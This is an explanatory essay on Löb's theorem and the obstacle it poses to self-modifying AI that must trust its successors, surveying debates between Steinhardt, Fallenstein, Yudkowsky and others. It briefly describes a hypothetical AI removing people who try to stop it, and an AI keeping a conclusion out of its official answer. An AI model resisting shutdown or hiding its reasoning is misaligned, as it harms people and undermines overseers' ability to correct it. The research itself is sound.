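# Whether human reasoning can safely self-modify, and what that implies for self-improving AI

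## Self-rewriting AI and Löb's theorem

Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change to the algorithms by which it reasons or chooses. An AI system able to do AI research could modify itself many times, and each version would have to judge whether the next one will still pursue the right goals. In 2013, Jacob Steinhardt and Benja Fallenstein disagreed about what kind of reasoning could support that judgement, in the comments under *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued that human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that limits what a formal proof system can establish about itself, and that AI reasoning therefore need not either. Fallenstein, a mathematician who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agreed about human reasoning but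 denied that it could reach the confidence that a long series of self-modifications needs. Steinhardt accepted, with hedges, that his view was roughly that some form of reasoning closer to human judgement than to formal proof might escape the theorem and still be safe enough. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that people could put a sufficiently well-designed machine to work designing a better one, and he later called the runaway process that might follow an "intelligence explosion". Fallenstein started from this idea in an interview with MIRI, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. She argued that if the process ends with machines far more capable than any person, what matters is the goals of the final machine, after very many improvements. Her example was a computer whose only aim is to calculate as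 many digits of π as possible. Such a machine would have a use for the atoms in human bodies and a reason to remove anyone who might try to stop it. Giving the first machine good goals is therefore not enough. Every rewrite, or step of self-modification, has to preserve those goals in the successor, the agent that results from it.

### What counts as self-modification

In the forum discussions, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used "self-modification" to mean an agent using high-level deliberation to edit its own low-level algorithms directly. This is narrower than what people usually mean when they say that humans modify themselves all the time. Changing one's diet to think more clearly does not qualify. Learning a habit, such as putting off decisions while angry, does not qualify either, because the person acquires a new policy without changing the machinery in the brain that acquires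 policies.

Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview for MIRI, used his own life as an example. His move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism changed much of how he handled evidence and argument, but as far as anyone knows, his brain's dopamine system kept using the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Under the narrow definition, he had learned a great deal without modifying himself.

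Self-modification is harder to define for machines. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), one commenter proposed defining it using Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A pocket calculator does not modify itself in this sense, because typing a number changes its memory but not its rules for handling numbers. Another commenter objected that a machine with a fixed table can emulate a second machine whose table changes, and it is unclear whether the pair should count. A third thought the interesting future agents would differ from present software in their ability to predict how their own beliefs will change and assess whether their decisions will improve as a result, rather than in self-modification.

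That last remark is the most useful one for understanding Löb's theorem. The difficulty is in judging, before the change, whether the resulting reasoner will reason well, not in overwriting code, which any computer can do.

### Formal systems and an agent that acts only on proof

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof in a formal system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A computer can check a proof without interpreting the sentences. A sentence is provable if it is the last line of some proof.

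Provability depends only on symbols and rules, so a provable sentence is not necessarily true. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger requirement, because a system can contain a false axiom and still never contradict itself. Mathematicians generally believe that Peano arithmetic is sound. The question here is whether it can prove its own soundness. This question makes sense because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to encode sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a sentence of arithmetic can express the claim that a certain sentence has a proof.

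Fallenstein described to MIRI a toy agent that uses these notions in the simplest possible way. Let G be the statement that the outcome is good. The agent reasons in a formal system T and takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G, written "b → G". The designers put whatever they care about into G and choose a T that they trust.

This agent will refuse to turn itself into an agent with bad goals, because it will find no proof that doing so leads to a good outcome. But it will also refuse to build a successor that has the same goal, reasons in the same T and follows the same rule. One would expect the agent to accept this successor on the grounds that it will act only when it has a proof that the action is good, so whatever it does will be good. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from using that argument.

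### Löb's theorem and its proof

□P is the statement that T proves P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T contains a modest amount of arithmetic and proves □P → P ("if T proves P, then P"), then T already proves P. The implication looks harmless because T is supposed to be trustworthy, but if T proved it for every sentence P, T would prove every sentence, including false ones.

T can prove "if this sentence has a proof, it is true" only for sentences it can already prove, where the implication adds nothing.

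The proof needs three facts about provability.

- If T proves P, then T also proves □P. Checking a given proof is a finite calculation, and T is strong enough to carry it out.
- T proves that □(P → Q) and □P together imply □Q. Given a proof of P → Q and a proof of P, one more inference yields Q.
- T proves □P → □□P. This is the first fact again, now as a theorem inside T.

It also needs a self-referential sentence. For any P, Gödel's method gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". In symbols, T proves L ↔ (□L → P). L resembles the puzzle "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", with provability in place of truth.

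Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then:

1. T proves L → (□L → P), because of how L was constructed.
2. A proof of L can therefore always grow into a proof of □L → P, and T can verify this, so T proves □L → □(□L → P).
3. Applying the second fact to the right-hand side, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. T also proves □L → □□L, by the third fact, so T proves □L → □P.
5. The supposition was that T proves □P → P. Hence T proves □L → P.
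6. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. Since T proves L, it proves □L as well, and from □L and □L → P it proves P.

The argument holds for any sentence P. If P is 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T does not prove 0 = 1, so T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Löb's theorem generalises.

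### The Löbian obstacle

The toy agent, A, is considering whether to build a successor, B, that would use the same T and the same rule. Building B is an action like any other, so A needs a proof in T that building B leads to G.

A cannot list the actions that B will take, since B will meet situations and find proofs that A has not foreseen. What A does know is B's rule: B will take an action b only if T proves b → G. From this A would like to conclude that b → G is true, and hence that whatever B does leads to G. To do so it needs T to prove

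□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that B might take. Each of these sentences has the form □P → P, with b → G in the place of P. By Löb's theorem, a T that proves all of them also proves b → G for every b. A would then have a proof that any action whatever leads to a good outcome, and the rule that was supposed to filter its actions would let everything through. Had A asked for the same assurance about all sentences, and not only those about its goal, T would prove every sentence there is, 0 = 1 included.

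So either T is worthless as a guide to action, or A cannot approve B on these grounds. This problem, the Löbian obstacle, is puzzling because A's argument seems perfectly good. The designers used the same argument when they built A. They trusted T, so they expected an agent that acts on proofs in T to act well. As Fallenstein pointed out to MIRI, the designers would have given A another system if they had not trusted T. But A cannot use T to reproduce the designers' reason for thinking A safe.

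Letting A assume that T is sound only moves the obstacle up one level. Perhaps A can prove that *if* T is sound, then B's actions are good, and perhaps that should be enough, since A relies on T in everything it does. But the toy rule requires an unconditional proof, so the designers would have to change it to let A act on whatever follows from T plus the assumption that T is sound. A could then approve a successor that reasons in plain T, but not one that uses A's own new rule, because Löb's theorem applies to T plus the assumption just as it applied to T.

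### Successors that must be weaker

The failed repair does contain a partial solution, because a system can prove that a weaker system is sound. Level 1 is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if Peano arithmetic proves P, then P" for every sentence P. Level 2 is level 1 plus the axiom "if level 1 proves P, then P" for every sentence P. Löb's theorem does not block either step, because neither system asserts its own soundness.

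Three generations of agents can now follow one another. The first reasons at level 2 and can prove that conclusions reached at level 1 are true, so it can approve a successor that reasons at level 1. That second agent can prove the same about plain Peano arithmetic and can approve a third agent that uses it. The third agent has no levels left, so it can only approve a successor that uses a fragment of Peano arithmetic.

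*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later forum post, states the general result in terms of trust, where trusting an agent means formally proving that its conclusions will be true. An agent can trust only agents whose reasoning systems are strictly weaker than its own. The post adds that this would be a problem for a person trying to build an artificial agent as much as for an agent thinking about its own future behaviour.

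A designer could begin with a billion levels instead of two, but every rewrite would still use up at least one, and no later agent could approve a return to a higher level. This is an odd way to build a self-improving machine, because the successors are supposed to become more capable, yet each can prove less than its predecessor. For instance, level 1 proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself does not prove. The improvement would have to come from faster hardware or better search while the proof system became weaker.

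Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The title refers to floor tiles, which repeat the same pattern. An agent tiles if it approves successors with the same decision rule and the same goals, generation after generation. *Seeking Collaborators*, a more recent research proposal, defines tiling more broadly, without mentioning proof. A set of properties tiles if, whenever both predecessor and successor have them, self-modification is guaranteed to leave those properties unchanged. The descending agents do not meet this definition, because the strength of their reasoning changes at every step.

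Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the descent, but did not consider them a plausible basis for a rational agent. The abstract that Yudkowsky posted with the draft describes the underlying puzzles as only partially addressed. The constructions show that it is mathematically possible for an agent that reasons by proof to avoid the descent, but leave open what a reasonable agent of this kind would look like.

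### Vingean reflection

A could approve B without any claim about the soundness of T by working out in advance everything B will do and proving separately that each action leads to G. Löb's theorem does not rule this out. But A would have to do all of B's thinking beforehand, and if A could do that, there would be little point in building B.

MIRI's researchers called the alternative Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, whose particular actions one cannot predict. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who stressed how hard it is to foresee what a greater intelligence would do. For example, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move, since anyone who could would be a grandmaster too. But the beginner can still be very confident that the grandmaster will win, because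 grandmasters want to win and are good at finding winning moves.

An agent that wants to build a smarter successor needs knowledge of the same general kind, and needs to be very confident in it. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on the subject by Fallenstein and Nate Soares, described the aim as making the initial agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if they are far more intelligent. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists Vingean reflection as a component of highly reliable agent design, along with decision theory and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out).

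In the 2013 exchange, Fallenstein explained the need for it by imagining a million AI systems, each of which builds the next. The builders of the first cannot examine the design of the millionth, because it will use principles they do not understand and its immediate designer will be far cleverer than they are. They can only argue that the millionth system is safe because the one before it builds only safe systems, and that one in turn came from a system that builds only safe systems. The first AI is not much cleverer than its builders, so it has to argue in the same way. But the Löbian obstacle prevents the toy agent from proving statements like "my successor will reason correctly about its own successor". In the toy model, then, Löb's theorem rules out the only sort of argument that could show the millionth system is safe.

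### Why the obstacle is not undecidability

Löb's theorem is related to two better-known results about undecidability. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Rice's theorem extends this to practically any question about what programs do. Both results rest on self-referential constructions much like the sentence L. The Löbian obstacle can look like another instance of the same problem, and Steinhardt's first objections compared the two. He noted that software engineers routinely prove facts about how programs behave, although the general problem is undecidable.

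They manage it by writing programs in forms that their tools can analyse, and they accept losing some correct programs that the tools cannot handle. A self-modifying agent could likewise require a proof of safety for every proposed rewrite, and accept that it would reject some safe ones. Steinhardt suggested this and did not think it very restrictive. Fallenstein agreed that it was not, but replied that MIRI's work on the problem had started from this requirement and had never been motivated by rewrites that are safe but cannot be proved so.

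The obstacle appears even in the simplest rewrite, where the agent replaces itself with an exact copy. The copy's program is clear, and the designers would approve it without hesitation. The agent does not approve it because doing so would amount to endorsing its own reasoning. More time to search for proofs or a more transparent programming language does not help.

A small example shows how the two problems differ. Suppose an agent wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It can prove that both routines return the same list for every input, so undecidability causes no trouble here. But the toy rule also requires it to prove that the agent with the new routine will act well, and it cannot prove that even of the agent with the old routine. A designer could add a special rule that allows any rewrite that provably leaves behaviour unchanged, and the faster routine would then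 pass. That rule could make the agent faster, but it would not allow a successor that makes different choices because it understands more, and such successors are the reason to want a self-improving AI.

### How far the toy agent is from real AI

Fallenstein told MIRI that she did not expect any realistic AI to find a mathematical proof that its actions lead to good outcomes. Practical systems will be uncertain about many things and will have to reason with probabilities. She still thought the toy model was relevant, for two reasons. First, simple ways of reasoning with probabilities also run into self-referential difficulties, so she doubted that introducing probabilities would by itself remove the problem. Second, an agent that rewrites itself billions of times needs extreme confidence in nearly every rewrite, and the only way she knew to get it was machine-checked proof.

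Her first reason has since weakened. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, but adds that he offered no positive result about when such agents tile. Fallenstein and Steinhardt's real disagreement was over the second reason, which does not depend on the first.

Yudkowsky defended the model on different grounds. In the 2013 post, he conceded that the paper was very far from describing how a realistic AI would work, and compared it to the theory of perfect chess. He argued that knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power does not get anyone close to building Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, but that someone who cannot explain even that is too confused about the game to have any hope of building a real chess player.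 He admitted he could not be certain the comparison held for self-modifying AI.

One critic in the discussion doubted that the paper's model was relevant. The critic wrote that a self-improving AI could be modelled in many other ways, such as a chess program that adjusts its own weights according to which settings win, or something like the Chinese economy. Without a reason to prefer agents that prove theorems, work on that one model was unlikely to matter. The reply in the paper's defence was that a formal model of an economy that builds another economy and preserves its basic prices would be welcome too, and that a first formalisation is useful because it lets people state exactly what it cannot do. This is a fair defence of the paper as research, but it does not answer the critic's point about relevance, since people can state a model's limits precisely even if it has little in common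 with the systems that are eventually built.

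## The argument that human reasoning avoids the obstacle

Steinhardt's first objection to the Löbian obstacle was that people do not seem to face it. Someone who promises to collect a friend from the airport next week expects that she will remember, still want to keep her word, and think sensibly about the traffic. She relies on her later reasoning without proof that it will be sound. Steinhardt had yet to see an argument for why an AI should be different.

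One commenter replied that people predict themselves with rules of thumb, which often fail, rather than with formal proofs. Steinhardt did not think this refuted the example, because people predict themselves and each other at least somewhat reliably, whatever method they use. He added that many of the logical difficulties apply equally to rules of thumb, and that where they do not, the difference deserves study.

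He also objected to how MIRI had chosen the problem. He found the argument for studying Löb's theorem very abstract and wanted to see a concrete system that ran into the obstacle. The examples he knew from his own work in AI and program verification suggested that systems do not. Fallenstein answered that she could supply toy examples, such as an agent that reasons by logic and has an exact description of its surroundings. She could not give a real-world example of a self-rewriting general AI that meets the obstacle, because she could not write down any general AI that works in the real world.

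### Doing something without understanding it

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had worked on probabilistic logic with MIRI, thought that Steinhardt had partly missed the point of the research. Christiano wrote that nobody yet had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", whether or not self-prediction is hard. People do reason this way, so if human reasoning has a natural formal description, that description contains something logicians do not yet understand. Christiano would have accepted a framework that justified such beliefs from past experience instead of by proof.

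Christiano thought Steinhardt was arguing that a problem cannot be important if people already solve it. Steinhardt agreed that this would be a bad argument, but he had meant that human reasoning looks so far from running into Gödel's or Löb's theorem that the theorems are an odd place to start.

Another commenter asked why anyone building an AI should care about the obstacle, since people predict themselves by extrapolating from experience and a general AI could do the same without encountering Löb's theorem. This is the most practical version of Steinhardt's argument. But the woman with the airport promise has a lifetime of evidence about how her brain behaves, and she will have the same brain next week. A rewritten agent has only its predecessor's record, and the more the rewrite changes, the less useful that record is for predicting the new agent's behavior. Human self-prediction is therefore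 good evidence that a reasoner can rely on its future conclusions without proving them sound, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when its machinery changes in between.

### The argument from evolution and culture

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who took part in the forum discussions, offered an argument that does involve changes to the machinery. It goes roughly as follows, though he left the fourth premise implicit.

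1. Genes and culture have changed how humans think a very large number of times. If humanity counts as a single agent, it has modified itself successfully again and again.
2. The same two processes produced individual people who can change their own thinking without stumbling over Löb's theorem.
3. Both processes probably relied on fairly simple searches, and not on sophisticated mathematical insight.
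4. AI developers also search for designs that work.
5. So AI developers will probably arrive at systems that can modify themselves, without first solving the Löbian obstacle.

Beckstead called the argument one of "many weak arguments" rather than a decisive one, and asked for a more detailed discussion of the analogy.

The first premise depends on what counts as success. Another commenter pointed out that many people of earlier ages would find modern humans monstrous. By their standards the future has already been lost, because nothing preserved their values. Genetic and cultural change can succeed in the sense that more people survive and know more, and still fail the test Fallenstein cared about, which is whether the last agent in the series wants what the first one wanted. Evolution also works on populations. A harmful mutation usually dies with its carriers while the rest of the species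 carries on, so the changes that survive are mostly ones that worked. A single agent that rewrites itself has no population to carry on if a change is harmful.

The second premise is true only if "self-modification" includes learning and new habits, which Yudkowsky's narrow definition leaves out. In a follow-up, a commenter tested whether the definition matters by treating a weather forecaster and her computer as one system. When she changes the computer's program because she expects better forecasts, the system modifies itself, and Löb's theorem causes no trouble. The commenter suggested that the theorem matters only when an agent compares basic standards for what to believe, not when it builds a faster computer or finds a better search algorithm.

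The toy agent would refuse even the forecaster's change, which counts against it as a model of ordinary technical progress. But the forecaster has an unstated advantage, because her own judgement isn't part of what she is changing and she can compare the new forecasts with the weather. An agent that replaces its own judgement has to use that same judgement to decide beforehand whether to make the change.

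The rest of the argument is stronger. Simple searches can produce capable reasoners that nobody understands, and developers can build one without a theory of self-trust. AI systems able to rewrite themselves will therefore probably appear whether or not anyone solves the obstacle. But this gives no reason to expect their goals to survive the rewriting, and Fallenstein saw that combination as the danger.

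### Successors that are easy to verify

Steinhardt's other argument came from program analysis, which develops methods for proving facts about software. An agent choosing its successor can pick one that these methods can check.

He described a program X that stores the state of the world in an array and keeps a running score called utility. At each step, the routine chooseAction selects what X does. X is evaluating whether to replace this routine with another, chooseAction2, and has to establish that the new routine will eventually score higher and stay ahead. This means there must be a number N such that utility2(n) > utility(n) for every step n after N.

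Steinhardt granted that this question is probably undecidable for arbitrary routines. He proposed dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and recording which pieces the new routine could lead to from each one. The result is a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a fixed table of possible moves. A computer can answer the question for this machine by examining the table. The table may include moves that never happen in reality, but it must include every move that does. A routine that passes the check is really better, though one that fails may still be fine.

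A heating controller shows how this works. The room starts at 10 degrees. The score is 1 whenever the room is between 18 and 22 degrees, and 0 otherwise. The old routine never turns the heater on, so the room stays at 10 degrees or below and always scores 0. The new routine turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off at 20 or above. At each step, the room warms by 1 to 2 degrees if the heater is on and cools by at most 1 degree if it is off.

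Temperature can take infinitely many values, so the check divides it into eight one-degree bands from 10 to 18 and a ninth piece for the comfortable range. From any cold band, the room moves up by at least one band per step and never goes past 20. Once it reaches the comfortable range, it stays there. The room is therefore comfortable after at most eight steps, and Steinhardt's condition holds with N = 7. If the check had treated all the cold temperatures as one piece, the table would have included a move from cold back to cold. The automaton would then have allowed a room that stays cold forever, and the check would have rejected the new routine even though it works.

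Steinhardt acknowledged that someone might call this a weak kind of proof, or object that an agent limited to such successors would be severely hampered. He answered that the agent can design its successors to suit the method, and that such methods have been extraordinarily successful on fairly complex systems.

### What undecidability rules out

Fallenstein did not dispute any of this, and sketched a proof that the general question is undecidable. Suppose some checker could correctly determine whether any candidate routine meets Steinhardt's condition, and suppose at least one routine, f, does meet it. One can then write a candidate that runs the checker on the candidate's own code. If the checker returns yes, the candidate behaves exactly like the old chooseAction, which cannot score higher than itself, so the yes is wrong. If the checker returns no, the candidate behaves like f, which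 meets the condition, so the no is wrong. Therefore no checker is right about every candidate. Fallenstein wrote that proofs of undecidability always work this way, and that they leave plenty of room for checkers that are right about an interesting class of programs.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of mathematics. The central theorem about self-modification concerns a fixed procedure that turns any program into its successor. It assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour, that the procedure turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program which never produces any output counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor. Under these conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program,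 whether the procedure leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because whether a program keeps its status depends only on what the program does, and some programs keep it while others do not.

In the preprint's example, a program is safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the rewrite keeps the answer to input 0 and discards all the others. The rewrite makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts an unsafe successor is never wrong. This contradicts the conclusion Gumbau Mezquita draws from the theorem, that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe even when the program itself is known to be safe. The only uncertainty in the example is whether the original program was safe.

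The inference does hold for some other rewrites. Suppose "safe" means returning 0 on input 0, and each successor returns on input 0 whatever its predecessor returned on input 1. Knowing that the predecessor is safe then gives no information about whether the successor is safe.

Even where the theorem applies, it concerns a single algorithm that must judge every program correctly. Steinhardt's agent only has to judge the successors it adopts correctly, and it can reject the rest. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that exhaustive search can certify one fixed, finite system, and states that the result does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe. The preprint also discusses proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that a simple checker can verify. It groups this method with other safeguards that give up some generality, speed or exactness, and Steinhardt's proposal likewise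 gives up generality.

The heating controller changed its behaviour, and a finite check certified the change. The preprint's stronger claim, that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, therefore does not follow. Another theorem in the preprint shows that if a verifier only observes behaviour on a finite set of inputs, a system can pass it at every stage and still misbehave on an input outside the set. This limits testing, but the automaton check avoids the problem because each band covers infinitely many temperatures.

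### The millionth descendant

Fallenstein replied that the program-analysis argument addresses a different problem. Today's tools analyze the details of a given program. They can prove, for instance, that a variable goes down by one on each pass through a loop, so the loop must end. The designers of a self-improving AI have to vouch for a program that creates a program that creates another, until some descendant goes out into the world and looks for the most efficient use of the transistors it finds there. She asked how the tools would show that a descendant with solar systems of computing hardware will avoid running simulations that happen to contain suffering beings.

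Neither people today nor the first AI in the series could divide that descendant's world into suitable pieces. Both have to trust the process that produces the descendant, as in Fallenstein's series of a million AI systems. Löb's theorem prevents the toy agent from using an argument that relies on such trust.

Fallenstein also thought Steinhardt was using the blocked reasoning himself, because his proposal to demand a safety proof for every modification sounds safe only to someone who believes that anything with such a proof is true. She considered the reasoning perfectly good and wanted the AI to be able to use it too. Steinhardt was not convinced that he would reason this way.

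Steinhardt's method can cover a long series of machines if the check never changes. The designers could prove once, in ordinary mathematics, that the automaton check is reliable, and require every descendant to pass it and hand it on unaltered. No agent would have to prove its own reasoning sound, because the check is far weaker than the mathematics used to prove it reliable. But the millionth descendant would still have to justify every change using the first designers' picture of the world. If they forgot that heaters can catch fire, no later agent could add fire to the check, however well it understood the danger. So Steinhardt's argument works when the designers can say in advance what will matter, but Fallenstein's objection still holds when later machines understand more than the designers did, as they would in an intelligence explosion.

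### Trusting a logic without proving it sound

In the 2021 post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers also started from the fact that people reason successfully without proving their reasoning sound. Rogers concluded that the obstacle rests on a mistaken idea of trust. A formal system only manipulates symbols. Its conclusions can be right or wrong about the world only once something connects the symbols to things, and soundness depends on that connection. A chess program that lacks the castling rule will reach false conclusions about some games, even if it applies its own rules of inference perfectly.

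On this view, no agent can prove within its own logic that the logic is sound, but an agent does not need such a proof. Any agent that acts on its conclusions already believes that its logic fits its surroundings. It holds this belief outside the logic, tests it by experience, and revises it when predictions fail. If agent A believes that the system T fits its surroundings, A can accept any valid proof in T, including one found by its successor B, which removes the obstacle.

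Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, objected that if the belief is added to T, the same obstacle applies to the extended theory, so A still cannot trust itself. Rogers answered that the belief does not change A's reasoning. Demski replied that A then holds the belief without using it, and every proof in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper still works. He repeatedly asked for a description of an agent that would behave differently, and did not find one in the post.

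Rogers clarified in the exchange that A relies only on the proofs that B hands over. B's other beliefs do not matter, and B could even be inconsistent, as long as the proofs are valid. Whether B will then act as it promised is a separate problem. Rogers also thought that any definition of trust under which an agent cannot trust itself must be a bad one. Demski used a more demanding definition, the willingness to rely on another agent for critical tasks. He later conceded that he had been stubborn in insisting on a definition that forces the obstacle to arise, and noted that the original paper says only that Löb's theorem naively *seems* to present one.

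A later commenter observed that Rogers and Demski were describing different kinds of delegation. In Rogers's version, B searches for proofs that A can check, while Demski wanted A to let B act on its own judgement. Rogers's version is useful for an AI assistant whose overseer stays in place to check its work. When an AI rewrites itself, the successor replaces the overseer, so nobody with the old standards is left to check. Rogers's remaining point is that an agent can use a logic without a proof that the logic is sound. People do this, but the point doesn't explain why it works.

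### Escape or opacity

Yudkowsky agreed that people who looked at their own source code would say "What?" rather than complain about a Löbian obstacle. He attributed this to their ignorance of exactly what would lead them to believe something. He thought human mathematical reasoning was more powerful than the standard axioms of set theory, even with strong extra axioms added. But nobody knows how mathematicians do it, what might go wrong, or what would change if someone began editing their neural circuits. The obstacle appears when researchers work with systems simple enough for them to specify what each system will believe.

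The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about what T can prove, and each has a counterpart for a person, say Anna. The first would be that whenever Anna believes something, she also believes that she believes it. The second would be that she draws the obvious consequences of her beliefs and knows that she does. The third would be that she knows the first is true of her. Real people satisfy none of the three reliably. Anna might distrust a colleague for years and discover this only when she notices that she always checks his work twice. Löb's theorem therefore does not apply to her beliefs.

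The theorem also fails to apply because most people expect some of their beliefs to be false. It is dangerous for an agent that accepts, without exception, that whatever it concludes is true. Anna could escape it because she cannot see her own reasoning clearly, or because she trusts that reasoning only up to a point. An AI that can read its own code might lose the first protection and keep the second.

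A theorem in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) offers a way to test whether people have some ability here that machines lack. It states that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

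The simplest version of the proof uses a program that queries the AI system about whether the program itself will stop. If the system answers that it will, the program runs forever. If the system gives any other response, the program stops at once. An accurate system cannot answer that the program stops, because that answer would make the program run forever. So it gives some other response, and the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can follow this argument and prove that the program stops, but the system cannot give that answer. Retraining the system to handle this program does not help, because a new program can be built around the retrained system.

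The same task can be built around Anna. A program shows her its own code and waits for an hour. If she presses a key marked "this program stops", it runs forever. If she does not, it stops when the hour is up. Suppose Anna is accurate, so she never presses the key wrongly. Then she never presses it, and the program stops. Her friend Ben, who assumes that she is accurate, can prove this in a few lines, but Anna cannot give that answer. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, an accurate person whom others trust does not reason at human level either. Ben would fail in the same way on a program built around him. The theorem shows a difference between what a reasoner can answer and what an outsider who trusts that reasoner can prove, whether the reasoner is a person or a machine.

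Anna seems to know the answer, because she can decide not to press the key, see that the program will therefore stop, and tell Ben. This works only because her belief is private, since the program reads the key and not her mind. An AI system could equally reach a conclusion internally and leave it out of its official answer. If the program could perfectly simulate Anna's brain, and ran forever whenever the simulated Anna came to believe that it would stop, she could only remain undecided or be wrong.

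Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Lucas and Penrose held that people can see the truth of sentences that a given machine cannot prove, so human insight exceeds anything a machine can do. A central objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Anna's case supports this objection. Ben can safely assume that she is accurate, but if Anna reasons "I am accurate, so the program will stop" and presses the key, she makes herself inaccurate.

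A reasoner who trusts herself only up to a point still faces the obstacle if the standard is strict enough. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that answers "halts" with some probability, which must be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. They construct a program that queries the system many times about whether the program itself will halt. The program tends to run forever if the system answers "halts" at least half the time, and to stop otherwise. Any nonzero probability of answering "halts" is therefore more than 0.25 away from the true probability. The system has to abstain every time, although the program stops with a probability of at least 0.99.

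This standard applies to every program, but people do not follow it. In the ordinary sense, a person is calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right over many judgements. Anna can get the puzzle about herself wrong and still be right in 90 per cent of the cases where she feels 90 per cent sure. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their theorem as a worst-case result and accept that a system subject to it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that programs that query an AI system about itself may become less far-fetched as such systems become more general.

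Steinhardt was therefore right that a reasoner can rely on its own future conclusions without running into Löb's theorem, and humans do this without any ability that machines lack. Humans avoid the obstacle partly because their own reasoning is opaque to them, but opacity would be a bad feature in an AI that has to judge its own successors. Humans also trust their reasoning while allowing that it may be mistaken, and this is worth copying. An AI that did the same could approve a successor without a proof, but the safety of the rewrite would then depend on how often its judgement was wrong.

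## The objection that human reasoning is not reliable enough

Fallenstein accepted Steinhardt's starting point that ordinary human reasoning should not run into Löb's theorem. By "ordinary" she excluded only people who write out proofs in a fixed formal system and have a computer check them. But she objected that informal judgement could not make anyone certain enough about the steps in a long series of rewrites.

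### An emulated brain that edits itself

To find where they disagreed, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself, a computer program that copies his brain closely enough to think as he does. The emulation wants to become superintelligent so that it can save the world, while keeping its values. It sets out to make billions of mostly small changes to itself. Before each one, it reasons carefully but imperfectly about whether the change is safe enough. Its reasoning starts at the human level and becomes better than human as the changes add up.

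Fallenstein expected the emulation either to fail, ending up with very different values or no longer functioning, or to give up before it had made its billion changes. In the second case, it would have thought hard about how much confidence each change requires and realized that ordinary reasoning could not supply enough. The only way she knew for a human to become confident enough about most of the changes was to use formally verified proofs. She told Steinhardt that she would think the Löbian obstacle less important in practice if she saw a convincing case that an emulation could safely make many changes by ordinary reasoning.

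Steinhardt did not offer such a case. He did not think the safety of self-modifying emulations was a good description of their disagreement, and the view he did accept was about some form of reasoning similar to human reasoning but safer. So even if Fallenstein is right about the emulation, her thought experiment counts only against human reasoning as it is.

The emulation is a generous test because it starts with human values and a working mind, both of which an AI's designers have to supply. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post, disputes that emulations are obviously more trustworthy than AI and expects them never to compete with purpose-built AI. But the thought experiment does not require anyone to build an emulation.

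Other outcomes are possible between Fallenstein's two endings. An emulation that gives up early might have made no changes, or it might have made a million successful ones. If a million were enough for its purpose, it would have succeeded. One critic asked Yudkowsky why an AI would need billions of successive self-modifications when humans do not, and Yudkowsky explained the purpose of his paper but did not defend the number. Fallenstein told MIRI that evolution had made relatively few tweaks to human brains in the last five million years. If so few tweaks did so much, a self-improving mind might improve greatly with far fewer than a billion. Fallenstein instead concluded that an AI would very likely go on to change its design much more fundamentally than evolution had changed ours.

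The emulation could also end up with slightly different values, as most people do over a lifetime, and still do roughly what the original Steinhardt would have wanted. Whether the difference stays small depends on how each mistake affects later decisions.

### Why people are weak evidence

According to one argument, people constantly make small changes to themselves without serious trouble, and determined people can keep their goals close to where they began. Yudkowsky replied that this does not show that human-quality reasoning is good enough to make billions of self-modifications in a row, because people do not make that many.

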